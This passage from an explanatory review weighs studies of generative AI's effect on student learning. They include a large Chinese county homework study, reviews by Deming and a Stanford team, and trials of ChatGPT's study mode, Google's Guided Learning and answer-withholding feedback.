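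People who spent more of the time working alone before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests they made had no detectable relation to improvement. This is what Ates's results would suggest. But people chose how long to think, so thinking longer may not have caused the improvement, and the interval around the estimated link with time alone only just excludes zero.

A much larger experiment found no loss once the AI was removed. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to work out what had gone wrong in a business and reply to an email from a boss. People with a GPT-4.1 assistant wrote far better replies. Immediately afterwards, without the assistant, they explained the cause of the problem and answered questions about it as well as people who had worked without AI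 throughout, and those with less education did slightly better (0.17 SD).

Heavy users of the assistant wrote strong replies whether or not they put in much effort. They did much better on the later questions only if they had also chosen to work hard at the task. Those questions were about the problem they had just solved, so they tested understanding of that problem rather than skill at solving new ones.

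### Homework in a Chinese county

The puzzle experiment took about an hour, while *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used 30 months of school records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. The records included homework marks, the time each assignment took, and marks in monthly closed-book exams. In a June 2025 survey, the students reported when they had first used generative AI, and about 80% had used it by then.

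The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. For students who started using AI in a given month, they measured the change in exam marks since the month before, then subtracted the change over the same period among students who never started. If the starters' marks fell by 20 points while the others' stayed level, the estimated effect would be −20 points.

Six months after students started using AI, their homework marks were 18% higher and each assignment took them about 45 minutes instead of 64, but their exam marks were 20% lower. Students who had used AI for two years or more scored 24% lower on the high-school entrance exam and 18% lower on the college entrance exam.

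Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished their homework in under 50 minutes, faster than almost anyone without AI. These students got high homework marks but low exam marks, which suggests that the AI was doing the homework. AI users who spent as long on their homework as non-users got similar exam marks.

Several findings support the view that using AI caused the fall in marks. Before the users started using AI, their marks were almost the same as those of students who never used it, and the two groups' marks moved in parallel. Students who reported using AI for less than an hour a week lost about 5%, while those who used it for five hours or more lost about 30%. The fall also appeared in county-wide exams, which a student's own teacher could not make easier.

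However, the students decided when to start using AI. A student who loses interest in school might use it to get homework out of the way, and her marks would have fallen anyway. Strömberg and colleagues reply that falls of 20% in six months were extremely rare among students who didn't use AI. This makes bad luck an unlikely explanation for most users, but it also shows how extraordinary the estimate is. In maths the loss was 0.84 SD, more than four times the loss in the Turkish trial. The researchers call the two results similar because both losses are around a fifth of the average mark, but the average in Turkey was so low that losing a few marks was a large percentage fall. Students saved only about 5% of their weekly study time on homework. The researchers think they probably outsourced other schoolwork too, and got less out of lessons as a result.

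The dates are the most awkward problem. The largest losses, about 25%, appear in early 2023, among students who said they had started using generative AI in September or October 2022. ChatGPT didn't come out until 30 November 2022, and students in mainland China could reach it only by getting round a ban. Doubao, one of the students' most popular tools, arrived in August 2023. It is hard to see which AI tool could have done these students' homework well enough to lower their marks by a quarter by February. Either they misremembered when they started, which is easy to do more than two years later, or something other than AI lowered their marks. The researchers argue that dates reported too early would only make the decline look slower, but that doesn't explain a steep fall before the tools were available.

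Few students had started that early, so this doesn't invalidate the whole study. The direction of its result is believable because it matches the Turkish trial, but the estimate of a fifth is probably too high.

The losses were smallest in Chinese (9%) and English (17%) and largest in subjects such as politics and geography (27% on average). Language exams are the closest of these to a beginner's writing, though still not very close. A pupil with homework in up to nine subjects also has more reason to have a chatbot do it than someone who writes stories in the evenings for pleasure.

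### Two reviews of the evidence

Deming reviewed 75 studies and judged most of them broadly positive, but he argues that unguided AI use is the harmful kind. He thinks most classrooms now have the worst arrangement, in which teachers either accept AI without clear guidelines or ban it but cannot enforce the ban. He describes a course at Brown University that had supposedly banned AI, where students averaged 96% on a take-home midterm. After the professor announced that the final would be supervised and in person, many students dropped the course, and the average fell to 49%.

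The Brown story shows that the midterm marks were a poor measure of what the students knew, but we can't tell from it how much using AI had harmed their learning, because the two exams were different and nobody knows how the students would have done in a supervised midterm.

The evidence for Deming's argument is mixed. In Turkey, the unguided chatbot GPT Base lowered students' exam marks. But Middlebury students who used ordinary ChatGPT as they pleased learned more than students without it. One reason may be that they knew they would be tested and paid partly by their scores, which gave them an incentive to use the AI well. A beginner revising a story on her own has no test to prepare for, so the Middlebury result may make unguided use look safer than it is.

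Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed much the same field for Stanford University in November 2026 and were more cautious. Their collection held 1,686 papers on AI in education, of which 52 gave strong causal evidence. The collection also includes surveys and reviews, so most of the other papers had not failed a test of quality. Of the 868 papers added since their previous review, 201 were trials or similar studies. A language model and then human reviewers narrowed these to 32.

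The Stanford team concluded that AI seems better for learning when students use it to understand something than when they use it to produce work, but that neither use helps consistently. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, an Education Week article, that almost all of the uses came with caveats.

One study in the review avoids the problem that students choose whether to use AI. Rismanchian and colleagues studied an American maths platform where some practice problems were plain text and others used graphs, which are harder to paste into a chatbot. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems. In supervised tests, they also did worse on text problems relative to graph problems. Because the study compares kinds of problem, it doesn't matter much whether AI users were lazier to begin with. It is probably better evidence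 than the Chinese study that students left to themselves let AI do some of the practice and learn less from it, though it is weaker evidence of how much they lose.

Deming advises thinking first and using AI afterwards, but the Stanford review found mixed results on timing. Delaying AI comments improved the code that American adults produced but didn't change how well German secondary students wrote. Ates's best groups also had to judge their own drafts, which a delay alone doesn't make learners do.

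Tallies like Deming's can make a field look more settled than it is. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 studies that pooled earlier research on AI in education. All 39 had positive results, and the audit found serious flaws that peer review had missed. Deming was more careful because he checked the preregistered studies separately, but there were only 14, so the true share with positive results could be anywhere from about a third to nearly nine in ten. The Stanford team's standard for causal evidence doesn't guarantee sound conclusions either. The team cites the MIT essay experiment as showing that students performed worse without AI after using it, but that experiment was far too small and confused to establish this.

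### Learning modes and how to leave them

Deming compared a student with a chatbot to Odysseus untying himself from the mast, because the full answer is always available and hard to resist. Chatbot companies now offer features meant to help students resist it. OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, and Google's Gemini has a similar feature called Guided Learning.

Study mode is mostly a set of hidden instructions. OpenAI wrote them with teachers and other experts so that ChatGPT would explain step by step, check understanding and guide practice, according to its *Understanding AI and learning outcomes*. The hint-giving tutor in Turkey worked on the same principle, but it also had teachers' notes on every problem.

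Chatbots don't always follow instructions of this kind. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* warned of "inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations" and said the company planned to train study mode's behaviour into its main models later. Furze (2025), in *First Impressions of ChatGPT's Study Mode*, tested it on a difficult maths problem in its first week and found that users could switch between models within study mode. The o3 model, then available to paying subscribers, differed from the others by replying briefly and prompting him to recall what he already knew. The amount of thinking study mode left to students therefore depended partly on which model they could afford.

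Learners can easily leave ChatGPT's study mode. At launch, they could turn it off in the middle of a conversation, and they could always open a new chat. Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) notes that even the team behind ChatGPT admits people can use the ordinary version as an "answer machine". Researchers who want to restrict AI have to block these alternatives, which nobody does for a writer at home. In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), an experiment on making writers engage with a task before they get AI help, the researchers blocked copying and pasting between the study's page and other windows so that participants couldn't easily bring in text from another chatbot.

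OpenAI tested study mode in a randomised trial with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics, and said the early results gave it confidence. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* points out that only the microeconomics students gained over traditional methods, and treats OpenAI's proposal for a new way of measuring learning as suspicious. That suspicion is fair, but there is better reason for doubt because the results were uneven and OpenAI was testing its own product.

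A trial of Google's Guided Learning in Sierra Leone was more encouraging. Teachers used it in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, and Deming calls the gains "huge" compared with ordinary teaching. But the pupils worked in pairs towards goals their teacher had set, so the trial tested lessons built around the tool and doesn't show whether a pupil working alone would keep it switched on.

Withholding answers isn't always better. The Stanford review describes an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which 199 American college students got feedback from GPT-5 on practice tasks. Some got the correct answer with an explanation at once, and others got encouragement and hints first. Those who got the answer at once did better on a later test, even though the hints took more mental effort and left students feeling more independent. These students got the answer as feedback on something they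 had already tried, while Turkish students with GPT Base could ask for it before starting, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

In another trial in the review, by Rotter and colleagues, software decided whether and when university students in Spain could use AI for a reading task, instead of leaving the choice to them. They scored higher afterwards than students with unrestricted access, but no higher than students without AI.
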